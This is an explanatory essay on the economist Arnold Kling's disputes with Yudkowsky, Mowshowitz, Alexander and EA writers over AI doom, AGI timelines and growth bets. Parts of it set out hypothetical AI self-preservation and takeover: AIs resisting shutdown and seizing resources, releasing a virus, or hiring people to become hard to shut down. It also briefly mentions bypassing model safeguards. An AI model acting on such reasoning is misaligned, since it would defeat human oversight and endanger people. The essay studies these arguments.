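# Arnold Kling's exchanges with rationalist and effective altruist writers on AI risk

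## Who is Arnold Kling, and what argument about AI was he answering?

Arnold Kling (born 1954) is an American economist who writes a daily newsletter, In My Tribe. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he has used the newsletter to dispute the case for AI doom, in which advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Most of the writers he argues with about this belong to two overlapping groups. The rationalists are a community of writers and readers around the websites LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten who study how to reason well and have long discussed AI risk. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good, and it funds much of the work on AI risk. Kling had read some of these writers for years before he argued with them about AI, and had presented one of them as a model of how to think.

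### An economist on the internet

Kling earned a doctorate in economics at MIT in 1980 and went to work at the Federal Reserve. He moved to the mortgage company Freddie Mac in 1986, then left in 1994 to start Homefair.com. It was one of the first commercial sites on the World Wide Web, according to Cato Unbound's *Arnold Kling*, and he sold it to Homestore.com in 1999. In *To My Readers*, an essay for new subscribers that he updated in May 2025, Kling recalls that only about 1,000 websites existed when he began, most of them belonging to universities. His first blog, The Internet Bubble Monitor, mocked dot-com valuations while the bubble was still inflating.

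Kling contributed to the economics blog EconLog from January 2003 to August 2012, according to Econlib's *Arnold Kling*. He also kept his own blog, and in November 2021 he moved to the publishing platform Substack and started In My Tribe. The "tribe" consists of public intellectuals who show careful reasoning. His favourite format is to quote someone else and add his own comment. Every few days he publishes a roundup in which he quotes many writers on recent events and comments on each.

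Kling starts from a libertarian position on most issues, though he does not always end there, and he sums up his economics as "Markets fail. Use markets." He shares what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, roughly the view that no plan will remove the limits of human knowledge and human nature. He distrusts people who claim to know how to fix markets through government policy. He says he values what he learned about organizations at Freddie Mac more than what he learned at MIT, where the leading professors were keener on mathematics than he could ever be. He also thinks that nobody can work everything out alone, so people decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe.

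### Scoring the intellectuals

If people choose their beliefs by choosing whom to trust, it matters who earns that trust. In the spring of 2021, Kling tried to address this with a game called Fantasy Intellectual Teams. He modeled it on fantasy baseball, in which fans draft teams of real players and collect points for what those players do on the field, but his players were public intellectuals. In *Some early reader nominations for FITs*, Kling wrote that he hoped "to generate a better prestige hierarchy of intellectuals".

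The first season began on April 1, 2021, and intellectuals could score in three ways: memes, bets, and steel-manning. They earned a point for a meme when one of their catchphrases appeared in at least three prominent places. A bet was a belief stated as a numerical probability. Steel-manning meant presenting an opposing view in a way that its holders would accept as fair. Kling explained in *RFC*, his original proposal for the rules, that a bet counted even if the player lost it, because stating odds shows that one has considered the possibility of being wrong.

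Kling ranked the teams in each category, gave them points by rank and added up the points, to stop a team from winning on one strength alone. In a league of ten, a team that came first, ninth, fifth and third in four categories would get 10, 2, 6 and 8 points, for a total of 26. Outscoring the next team by a hundred bets earned no more points than outscoring it by one.

Ten of Kling's readers drafted 150 names, including three writers who later figure in his arguments about AI. Scott Alexander went fourth, Eliezer Yudkowsky 86th and Zvi Mowshowitz 106th. The order means little, since the readers did the choosing and the podcaster Joe Rogan went first. Kling warned against reading much into it and thought that about a third of the picks reflected the readers' sympathies. He did think highly of Alexander, whom he expected to be "a monster" at steel-manning and bets.

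Kling widened the categories for a second contest in May. Intellectuals could now earn points for admitting a weakness in their own position, for reconsidering a view and explaining why, or for summarizing the best research on both sides of a specific question. Kling's example of steel-manning in *Fantasy Intellectual Teams* was Alexander's review of a book by the writer Freddie deBoer. The final table in *Category Leaders* is dated June 3, so it most likely belongs to the May contest. Alexander had 10 points for openness to changing views, tied for first with the journalist Robert Wright, and 7 for research, one behind the economist Emily Oster. Mowshowitz had 3 for bets, one behind the two leaders. Yudkowsky does not appear, but the table lists only the top four in each category, so he may still have scored points.

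In *To My Readers*, Kling still names Alexander among the high scorers he admires, and Mowshowitz among the writers he has recently cited most. He admired the way they argued, putting numbers on beliefs, taking the other side seriously, and saying what would count against their own views. The game gave no points for being right, so Kling could consider a writer exemplary and still think that writer badly mistaken about AI, which is roughly what happened.

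### The writers he was reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and LessWrong, the site the rationalists gathered around. He has argued for about two decades that AI more capable than humans would probably destroy us.

Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten and previously wrote Slate Star Codex. He is probably the most widely read rationalist, and he often defends EA. Zvi Mowshowitz, also a rationalist, is a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, includes a long weekly roundup on AI. He is more sympathetic to EA's worries about AI than to EA as a movement.

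Holden Karnofsky comes from the EA side. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and then Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. He later joined the AI company Anthropic. Kelsey Piper is a journalist with long ties to both groups. She wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox inspired by EA, and then moved to the magazine The Argument.

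### The case for doom in five steps

Yudkowsky made his case for years in long, scattered online essays. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, put it into a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

1. Companies can build superintelligence, perhaps soon. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do about everything a capable person can do with their mind. The gap between the two might close quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Nor will humanity simply choose to abstain. *The Alignment Problem*, a summary of Yudkowsky's views by a more optimistic writer, explains that in his opinion humanity lacks the coordination to hold back.

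2. Its goals will not reliably be ours. Making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend is called alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to do it for a superintelligence. Developers do not write an AI's goals into it line by line. They train it until it behaves acceptably, and acceptable behaviour in training is weak evidence about what the system will pursue elsewhere. Even simple chatbots have surprised their makers: Microsoft's threatened a New York Times reporter, and Elon Musk's Grok called itself MechaHitler.

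3. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and to resist being shut down. A system that wants to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none at all once someone has switched it off. It need not hate anyone. People could die as a side effect, for instance if the AI had another use for the oxygen in the atmosphere, or wanted to make sure that nobody built a rival to it.

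4. It could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a modern military facing an army from the 1800s. They also tell a story in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures. They do not predict that particular plot. Their point is that a much smarter opponent would have many ways to win, including ways that no human has thought of.

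5. There is no second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with an AI strong enough to defeat humanity would leave nobody to learn from it. Methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work on the stronger one the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced in the way that treaties limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

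Each step depends on the ones before it, and readers who share the general worry find some steps stronger than others. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by someone who agrees with about half of the book, accepts the fourth step almost entirely. The reviewer compares human plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds staging a cookie raid. The reviewer was unsure about the second step before reading the book and remained unsure afterwards, partly because today's systems are perfectly predictable on wide classes of questions.

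The reviewer mainly objects to the assumption, beneath the third step, that a superintelligence would have long-term goals. Perhaps a company could build a vastly better ChatGPT that answers questions honestly and has no other goals, and ask it how to cure cancer. The book assumes that nobody can do this in the near term, but barely argues for it. The reviewer also doubts that a laboratory might accidentally create superintelligence overnight. That matters for the fifth step, because if progress is gradual, people may see dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and have time to correct it.

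A critic who refutes any one of the five steps defeats the argument that doom is nearly certain, but not the weaker argument that the danger is large enough to act on. In an analogy reported by The Argument, Yudkowsky says that anyone who believed an airliner had an even chance of crashing would ground it first and run the tests afterwards.

Alexander and Mowshowitz both take the case seriously but do not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of catastrophe at about one in three. He thought it possible that weaker AIs would misbehave visibly, or help with alignment research, before anyone built one that could kill everybody, which would weaken the fifth step. Mowshowitz is closer to Yudkowsky and has put the chance of doom at around 60 percent. Both estimates are still alarming, and Kling disagrees with both men, but not in the same way that he disagrees with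 a book that has "everyone dies" in its title.

### An early user of ChatGPT

Kling doubts the danger from AI and doubts that AGI is a useful idea, but he never dismissed the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a large language model (LLM), on November 30, 2022. An LLM is an AI trained on text to continue and answer text. By December 19, Kling was discussing ChatGPT with the economist Russ Roberts on an hour-long episode of the EconTalk podcast, *Arnold Kling on Twitter, FTX, and ChatGPT* (2022). They also covered Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of EA's biggest donors. On AI, they mainly discussed what role would remain for humans.

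A writer for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, described Kling and the economist Tyler Cowen as "extremely bullish" on ChatGPT and tried the program because of them.

Over the following months Kling wrote often about ChatGPT and held online discussions of it with his readers. His posts from early 2023 include one on five ChatGPT businesses, one on the economic consequences of LLMs and one on what he did and did not know about the program. In the title of another, he asked whether people could stop treating ChatGPT as if it were human. He also began a series of LLM news roundups alongside his usual links posts. By the end of 2023 he had made a customized version of GPT to grade essays. He tried it on a piece by the economics writer Noah Smith, published a series of results and invited readers to test it on op-eds of their choice. Two and a half years earlier,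 he had asked ten readers to keep score by hand.

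## What has Kling said against the case for AI doom, and how have Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz answered?

In April 2025 Kling published a post titled *Anthony Downs on the alignment problem*. Downs was an economist who wrote about bureaucracy, and "the alignment problem" is AI researchers' name for the second step of the case for doom. Neither Yudkowsky nor Mowshowitz is known to have replied directly to Kling about the danger, but both answered other sceptics in 2023, and some of those answers are relevant to how far AI resembles a human organization.

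### Aligning a bureau

The American economist Anthony Downs studied politics by assuming that the people in it have interests of their own. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), he applied this assumption to government officials and sorted them by what they want. Climbers want more power, income and prestige, while conservers want to keep what they have. Zealots are devoted to a narrow policy, and advocates to a broader function or to the whole bureau. Statesmen care about society at large, but they are not always good at running their own office.

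The head of a bureau has to give orders in general terms, so officials lower down fill in the details and can do so partly to suit themselves. Small departures add up. If an order passes through six officials, and each carries out 90 percent of what the person above intended, only about 53 percent of the original intention survives (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Downs concluded that nobody can fully control a large organization. Closer supervision helps only up to a point, because subordinates work harder to get around it.

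A bureau can limit the damage by recruiting people who already share its goals and teaching newcomers its outlook. Its head can also give two offices overlapping duties, so that each has a reason to report the other's failures, or bypass middle managers and ask the staff directly. Armies and tax agencies work well enough with these methods, though their staff are never fully obedient.

AI developers have rough counterparts to most of this. They train a model towards the conduct they want, test it before release, and sometimes use one model to watch another. The comparison with a bureau supports Yudkowsky in one respect, because if employers cannot fully align human beings, whose motives they understand fairly well, they should not expect to fully align a machine. But it also suggests that imperfect alignment is normal and that people can live with it. People even delegate successfully to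 agents who know far more than they do. A patient cannot check a surgeon's work but can get a second opinion, and a surgeon who does bad work can lose their licence.

How far this applies to AI depends on why bureaus stay manageable. An official who ignores orders is still one person of ordinary ability. Colleagues can usually work out what the official did, and the bureau can dismiss them. The AI in Yudkowsky's argument would be much more capable than its overseers and would have a reason to resist dismissal. It resembles Downs's zealot more than his conserver, since it would pursue a narrow goal at the expense of everything else.

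The analogy is therefore useful for AI systems that people can still check and replace, including systems that are better than their users at particular tasks. If that stage lasts a long time, people may learn enough from it to make doom much less likely than Yudkowsky thinks. The analogy is little reassurance about a superintelligence, because ordinary means of control depend on the supervisor, or someone the supervisor can hire, being able to catch a subordinate who misbehaves.

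### Setting AI against AI

The analogy might still work if AI systems do the catching. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a version of this argument in the summer of 2023, and Mowshowitz quoted it in his weekly roundup *AI #27*. Belrose held that the harm an AI can do depends on its power relative to other AIs. Defenders with comparable systems could, for example, detect propaganda or design vaccines that spread from person to person to protect against biological weapons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the principle but doubted that it would work soon. The best existing examples he could think of were spam and malware filters, and neither is great.

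Mowshowitz agreed that attackers do not automatically have the advantage, but thought they were more likely to have it. A defender usually has to choose protections first, and the attacker can then study them and pick the time, place and method. Vaccinating a population in advance would cost many orders of magnitude more than the cheapest biological attack the vaccines didn't cover.

Mowshowitz explains much as an economist would why the world is not already full of successful attacks. Societies can impose penalties far larger than what one person could gain from a crime. People also have limited brainpower and find it hard to coordinate, so nobody gets too far ahead of everyone else. Most people also have strong instincts to enforce rules, even when doing so harms them somewhat. He does not expect most of these conditions to hold for advanced AI.

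That list includes much of what makes a bureau governable, so it is probably the passage in Mowshowitz's writing most relevant to the Downs comparison, although he wrote it well before Kling's post and about something else. A critic could reply that rival companies might keep several AIs at similar levels of ability, and then some of the old checks would still work. Mowshowitz argues that even then, to keep up with a hostile AI, people would have to let the friendly one act faster and more freely, and so hand it more and more control. They would be relying on their own AI being aligned, which is the point in dispute.

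Belrose's argument is strongest against the idea that a single dangerous system would face a defenceless world. It gives less reason to think that humans would remain in charge of the defence.

### Fixing problems as they appear

The fifth step of the case for doom is that there is no second try. The essayist Rohit Krishnan disputed this on the podcast Bretton Goods in 2023. Tyler Cowen linked to the interview, and *AI #27* discusses it at length. According to Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him, Krishnan argued that society corrects itself because companies deploy a system only if it solves a real problem, hold it back if it has serious flaws, and fix those flaws before building the next version. Krishnan also argued that nobody knows what future systems will be like and that fears about them require many assumptions.

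Mowshowitz replied that companies do not behave this way. Microsoft had released Bing's chatbot and Google had released Bard, both with obvious faults. Anyone who cared enough could get around the safeguards on any leading model. Krishnan said developers would need to stop models from making up answers and prevent prompt injection, in which outside text overrides a model's instructions, before AI could spread widely. Mowshowitz pointed out that AI was already spreading as fast as manufacturers could make the chips. He also predicted that unsolved problems in GPT-4 would not stop OpenAI from building GPT-5.

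He was right. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, both problems were reduced but still present. Krishnan could fairly answer that none of these flaws had led to anything like a catastrophe, and that companies had improved their products under pressure from customers. People do correct ordinary defects in AI, though untidily and after release.

Mowshowitz argued that an AI that resists correction would be harder to fix than a tool with no mind of its own. Only humans influence how such a tool changes, and its faults tend to disappear over time. A sufficiently capable AI might protect its own faults or make them worse, and methods that had worked on earlier models could stop working. He added that if future systems will be unpredictably different from present ones, that is a reason to worry more.

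He also thought Krishnan's argument implied a strong case for banning the public release of powerful models, even though Krishnan opposed nearly all AI regulation. If safety comes from large companies that fear lawsuits and bad publicity, that protection fails once anyone can download a powerful model and run it.

Mowshowitz dismissed the complaint about assumptions, as well as people who know the arguments and still call the danger science fiction. He was a little too quick, because each uncertain step makes an argument less likely to hold. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance. At 95 percent per step, it has about a 77 percent chance. The complaint therefore weakens the case for Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but not the case for taking precautions.

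The third step is that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and resist being shut down. Krishnan had said that the explanations he heard sounded like a stupid person trying to convey an idea they did not understand. Mowshowitz welcomed the candour and conceded that people who did understand the idea needed to explain it better, but he did not offer a better explanation there.

### Asking how an AI would win

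Many people who doubt the fourth step ask how exactly a superintelligence would defeat humanity. *AI #27* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky explains why he finds this question hard to answer. Some listeners, he says, reject any story that involves technology that does not yet exist. They also want to hear the winning moves in about a minute, when his point is that a stronger player will find better moves than any he can name.

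He could tell them that robotic cars will run people over, but he refuses because the story is wrong. Cars could not kill everyone, and an AI that did would also need power plants and factories that run without people, or it would soon stop working.

Yudkowsky's preferred example starts from algae, which are in effect tiny solar-powered factories that build copies of themselves. Their ribosomes assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Proteins are chemically weak compared with what might be possible, so a superintelligence could take over this machinery and improve on it without needing to seize human factories. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds absurd to someone who thinks of algae as green slime.

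Another writer suggested asking parents to remember how easily they see through a small child's schemes. Yudkowsky expected people to take offence at being compared to the child. He thinks people lack the skill of taking the opponent's side and searching for ways to beat their own, which is notoriously hard to teach.

A sceptic should accept that he cannot be expected to name the winning plan, but his reply does not show that one exists. The chess comparison holds only if both sides start with enough pieces, since even a very strong player loses with a large enough handicap. An AI in a data centre starts with no hands and no laboratory, and it depends on electricity that people supply. However intelligent it is, it would still need to run experiments, some of them slow. How much these limits would hold it back is a factual question that analogies with chess or children cannot settle.

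Mowshowitz's own version deals with the handicap more directly and needs no new biology. The AI earns money and pays people to work for it. Those workers earn it more money, make it harder to shut down, and eventually build the tools that mean it no longer needs them. If one person refuses, the AI hires another. He says the plan is far from the best available and that the AI could improve on it at any point.

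The obvious objection is that people would notice. Mowshowitz thinks they might, but that they would not fight back effectively, even if the AI did nothing to stop them. The second claim is an assertion. Governments do freeze bank accounts and close businesses, and other firms, perhaps with AIs of their own, would have reasons to resist a competitor that was buying up the world. But an AI that made many people rich would also have many defenders. The story shows that an AI could hire people to do physical work, which weakens any objection that rests on its having no body.

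### When to trust a government

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky called in TIME for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Few policies would require more of governments, and Kling already distrusts government plans to fix markets.

Mowshowitz starts from much the same view. On most issues, including most of those that came up during the Covid pandemic, he would argue that strong government coordination was either impossible or worse than the problem it was meant to solve. He makes an exception for AI because he believes that this problem would kill everyone. He otherwise favours building, and encourages readers who want to do something useful to build apartment blocks, wind turbines and new cities, but asks them to hold off on more capable AI models.

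He also denies that leaving AI alone would protect freedom. Suppose a society wants to prevent fake pornographic images of real people. He says it can restrict the models that make such images, let everyone have the models and search people's private files, or accept that people will make the images in private and punish the few it catches. A libertarian may well prefer the third option, but it is much less attractive when somebody might make a biological weapon in private.

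The exception still depends on the earlier steps. Someone who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone can support a worldwide ban while distrusting every government that would enforce it. But people who share Kling's doubts about the danger have no reason to make the exception, and would see the ban as one more plan that requires officials to know and control more than they can. Downs's account of how orders weaken as they are passed down also applies to the officials enforcing such a ban.

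## What divides Kling from Scott Alexander and effective altruist writers on how far and how fast AI will go?

The case for doom starts with the claim that companies can build superintelligence, perhaps soon. Kling and Alexander disagree about this claim, though both think AI will change the economy a great deal. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. Kling is sceptical about AGI, and he expects health care and education to take decades to change.

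Kling and Alexander have had no known direct exchange about AI, apart from Kling's comments on a bet that someone else offered Alexander, so this comparison relies mostly on what each has written for his own readers.

### A general-purpose technology

In *Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, posted on October 8, 2026, Kling (2026) counted the political analyst Yuval Levin as a fellow sceptic about AGI. He answered a few readers' comments in a second post the same day. Narrow AI usually means a system, such as a chess program, that does particular tasks well but cannot transfer that ability to most others.

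Kling thinks highly of the technology despite this scepticism. In his column *AI and economic growth* (June 30, 2025), he gave a 90 percent probability that the new AI models are a general-purpose technology, economists' term for an invention that eventually raises productivity in many industries, such as the electric motor. He put computers and the internet in the same class, and thought they had helped finance and logistics most.

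"General" means different things in "general-purpose technology" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). An electric motor is a general-purpose technology because people can use it in lathes, refrigerators, lifts and other machines, though somebody has to design each one. AGI could itself do nearly any mental work. Kling can therefore expect AI to spread through the whole economy and still doubt that any AI will do everything a capable person can do.

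The difference matters for predictions of doom because motors do not design better motors. In the classic argument for recursive self-improvement, the mathematician Irving John Good wrote in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the argument in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

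But self-improvement may not need a machine as general as Good's. An AI could be poor at most jobs and still be excellent at programming and AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Alexander has written with, tracks a milestone called the automated coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. If a fairly narrow system can reach that milestone, doubts about AGI are not enough to refute the first step. A sceptic would also have to explain why faster AI research would not produce the missing abilities.

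### From Kurzweil to Levin

Around 2005, long before ChatGPT, Kling was thinking about the economics of very capable AI and writing about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that AI would bring enormous wealth. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, has reprinted some of this writing. According to its *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), Kling suggested that growth would make the debts Americans were worrying about "seem like a molehill by 2040".

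He also sketched four futures, which FAI retells in terms of AGI. They depend on whether AGI arrives and whether the United States cuts entitlements such as Medicare. If neither happens, the country faces economic and political collapse. If only the cuts happen, it grows slowly. If both happen, prudent households can pay for their own retirement out of high incomes. If AGI arrives without cuts, the country becomes rich enough to afford its welfare state.

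Kling's test for that last case was that output per person in 2025 would be more than five times what it was when he wrote, which would have taken growth of about 8.4 percent a year for twenty years. By FAI's figures, output per person rose by about 60 percent, or a little over 2 percent a year. Kling offered the case as one of four possibilities, not as a forecast, so this is not a failed prediction. But the test shows that a technology would have to deliver far more growth than the internet did to settle the kind of problem economists worry about.

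In January 2026 FAI described Kling in a footnote as ambivalent about whether we are on the path to AGI. By October he was calling himself a sceptic. He seems to have become more doubtful about AGI in a year when AI improved very quickly, though one word in FAI's footnote is weak evidence of what he thought before.

### A bet offered to Alexander

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the economy would stay basically normal until February 14, 2029. DeBoer chose measures such as unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality because he thinks terms like AGI are too vague and let people change the criteria later. He wins only if all his conditions hold, including that no occupational category in the official US statistics loses half its jobs.

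In *AI and the Economy*, Kling thought that condition rash, since some tiny job category might fall from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Otherwise he gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning. But he did not share deBoer's scepticism, and expected many or all of the benchmarks to be breached over six or eight years. Students at the University of Austin were already using OpenClaw, an AI agent that had not existed a few weeks earlier, and Kling expected them to be "running laps around today's work force".

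This is a bold forecast for someone who doubts AGI. Six to eight years from then is 2032 to 2034. DeBoer had set his unemployment threshold at 18 percent, and in a comment under Kling's post he defended the figure by pointing out that unemployment had reached 15 percent about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. A disaster unrelated to AI could also lose deBoer the bet, so the 60 percent is limited evidence of Kling's view of AI.

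Alexander's own estimates don't imply that deBoer would lose, either. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He gives a 25 percent chance that it would then take less than three years before AI was actually doing even half of those jobs, and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than ten.

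If the two estimates are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and takes over half of knowledge work within the next three years is about 6 percent (0.25 × 0.25), and those three years could run past deBoer's deadline. Some of deBoer's thresholds could be reached sooner, since unemployment would become very high well before AI took over half of knowledge work. But Alexander could expect a fairly ordinary 2029 without contradicting himself. He and Kling differ much more about the decade after that.

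### How quickly people will use it

Kling expects a delay because general-purpose technologies always raise productivity with a lag. People take time to adopt them, and cultures resist. In the longer term, he asks what AI can do for health care and education. For more than a century, productivity in food and manufactured goods has risen faster than demand, so their relative prices have fallen. In health care and education, demand has risen faster than productivity, so relative prices have gone up. Kling thinks AI has high potential in both fields, but he would bet that productivity there won't outpace demand for at least two or three decades.

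The column responded to the economist Luis Garicano, who had observed that although light became vastly cheaper after 1800, people now use perhaps 100 times as much of it, not 40,000 times as much. Kling disliked the example, because no general-purpose technology had suddenly appeared in lighting, but he accepted the point about demand. If AI doubles output in half of the economy and changes nothing in the other half, total output rises by 50 percent. But people do not want twice as much of everything, so money and workers move to the half where productivity has not risen. The next doubling then adds less, and over time overall growth slows towards the rate of the slow sectors.

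Alexander helped write a scenario of much faster change, *AI 2027*, with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Published in April 2025, it describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a slower pace in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, on the grounds that institutions adopt AI slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. Hospitals and courts, for example, still mostly use simple statistical tools to make predictions about patients and defendants.

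Alexander helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, which bears directly on Kling's timetable, though it was not addressed to him. The group argued that how fast AI spreads depends more on the boldest users than on the cautious ones. Hospitals may have been slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, but in one study 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Alexander, who is a doctor, thought the figure sounded right. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

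These numbers show that people adopt AI quickly, but they are weaker evidence about productivity. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes and still see the same number of patients, in a hospital with the same number of staff. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a finding that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair, but Kling's claim is about the cost of health care and education, which depends heavily on how many hours of skilled work they take.

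Alexander's best argument for speed is that AGI could manage its own adoption. A company that bought computers also needed technicians, security experts and specialized software, but AGI could do that work itself and even train the staff. He thinks regulation is the main thing that might slow adoption, although he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's self-driving taxis by only about five years. Kling expects the longest wait in health care and education, where regulation is among the heaviest in the economy.

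The AI Futures Project avoids this objection by focusing mainly on adoption inside AI companies, governments and the military. Kling's reasons for slow diffusion hardly apply to AI companies, which face little regulation and use their newest models at once. If AI research speeds up enough there, superintelligence could exist before schools have settled how to use chatbots. Alexander expects something like this. His median estimate for the time from AGI to AI that outdoes the top human geniuses is four years, compared with ten years for diffusion.

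### Bets on growth

Bryan Caplan, an economist who used to write EconLog with Kling, has bet Holden Karnofsky on how much AI will change the world economy. Caplan thinks AI will be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. Karnofsky expects drastic change but does not know whether it will be good or bad.

Caplan gives the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They will adjust the payment for inflation.

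To quadruple in twenty years, the world economy would have to grow by an average of about 7.2 percent a year, doubling every ten years. At 3 percent a year, roughly its usual rate, it would be only about 1.8 times as large in 2044. If growth stayed at 3 percent until 2034, it would have to average about 11.5 percent a year over the next decade for the economy to quadruple by 2044. In Alexander's scenario, growth also accelerates late, and GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s.

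Karnofsky does not have to think this likely. He is risking $1,000 to win $5,000, so the bet makes sense for him if he puts the chance above one in six. One can also infer little about doom from the bet. Karnofsky cannot collect if AI kills everyone, because the payment lapses if either man dies before the result is clear. Caplan has agreed to count goods that misaligned AIs produce for their own purposes, so Karnofsky could win because of an enormous boom from which people got nothing.

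Kling's June 2025 column mostly supports Caplan's side. If AI spreads slowly, and health care and education take two or three decades to turn around, a fourfold rise by 2044 would be hard to reach. Kling's later forecast for deBoer's benchmarks fits Caplan's view less well, since Caplan doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon.

Kling also has reservations about the measure, and called it brave to use a single number to compare an economy of horseshoes and wheat with one of smartphones and pizza delivery. Caplan and Karnofsky deal with this by ignoring the official figures where necessary and letting Caplan judge what output "conceptually" was. That helps with production that statisticians miss, but it does not settle how to value products that nobody could buy in 2024. If output in 2044 is between three and five times its 2024 level, two honest economists could disagree about who won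 the bet.

A newer bet is harder for believers in fast growth to win. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, and two partners agreed in August 2026 with the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count.

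At that rate an economy would double in about five years. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet is worthwhile for them if they think their chance of winning is better than one in five. Kling included Moll's views on GDP growth in his economics and AI roundup of October 11, 2026. If MacAskill loses, Alexander's timetable could still be right, because Alexander does not expect the boom until several years after 2033.

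### AI that improves AI

The day after his posts on narrow intelligence, Kling led his AI links with Kelsey Piper's writing on recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement is the hardest part of the subject for someone who doubts AGI, because a system that is good at AI research might use that skill to gain the abilities it lacks in other areas.

The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that a loop of AI self-improvement would begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a sudden takeoff. The group answered that its own model has no sudden moment either, but that continuous change can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AI has to learn some things slowly from the real world, as self-driving cars did over two decades. The group replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months,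 so the delay reflects how much data present AI needs, and future AI may need less.

Alexander is less certain than his reputation suggests, and calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model. AI could supply far more research talent than there are computers for it to use, and nobody knows whether progress would then accelerate sharply or fizzle out. Economists will recognize the problem, since adding more of one input usually helps less and less when another is fixed. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current forecasts, which are later than those in *AI 2027*, and prefers the later ones among them. But the group shortened its timelines in 2026, when Kokotajlo's median estimate for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

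METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, provided some evidence in November 2026 when it published an assessment of research at Anthropic. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Without that extra help, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

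The finding is strong evidence against the view that AI cannot do much for AI research, but it does not yet show that each speedup leads to another. A company could double its pace once by giving every researcher an excellent assistant and then stay at the new speed. If the pace doubles again with a similar number of people and computers, a one-time gain will no longer explain it.

The way AI models improve is also relevant to Kling's doubts. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a LessWrong post by invertedpassion (2026), describes a $10 billion industry that builds training exercises for AI. A firm might hire an expert in cross-border buyouts to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these exercises to train their models. This looks much like fitting electric motors to one machine after another, and it suits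 Kling's picture better than the idea of a single mind that can learn anything.

But AI agents now help to build the exercises, and can help interview the experts. If companies can add narrow skills fast enough, those skills may cover most of the economy, and it will matter much less whether anyone calls the AI general. invertedpassion expects even superintelligence to be "jagged", meaning much better than people at some things and worse at others.

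It is harder to say whether such skills add up to a whole job. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues that AI is in a sense already clever enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. But it still gets confused, shows little initiative, has a poor grasp of its situation and makes things up. He thinks it is improving quickly on these points too, though he admits this is partly an impression.

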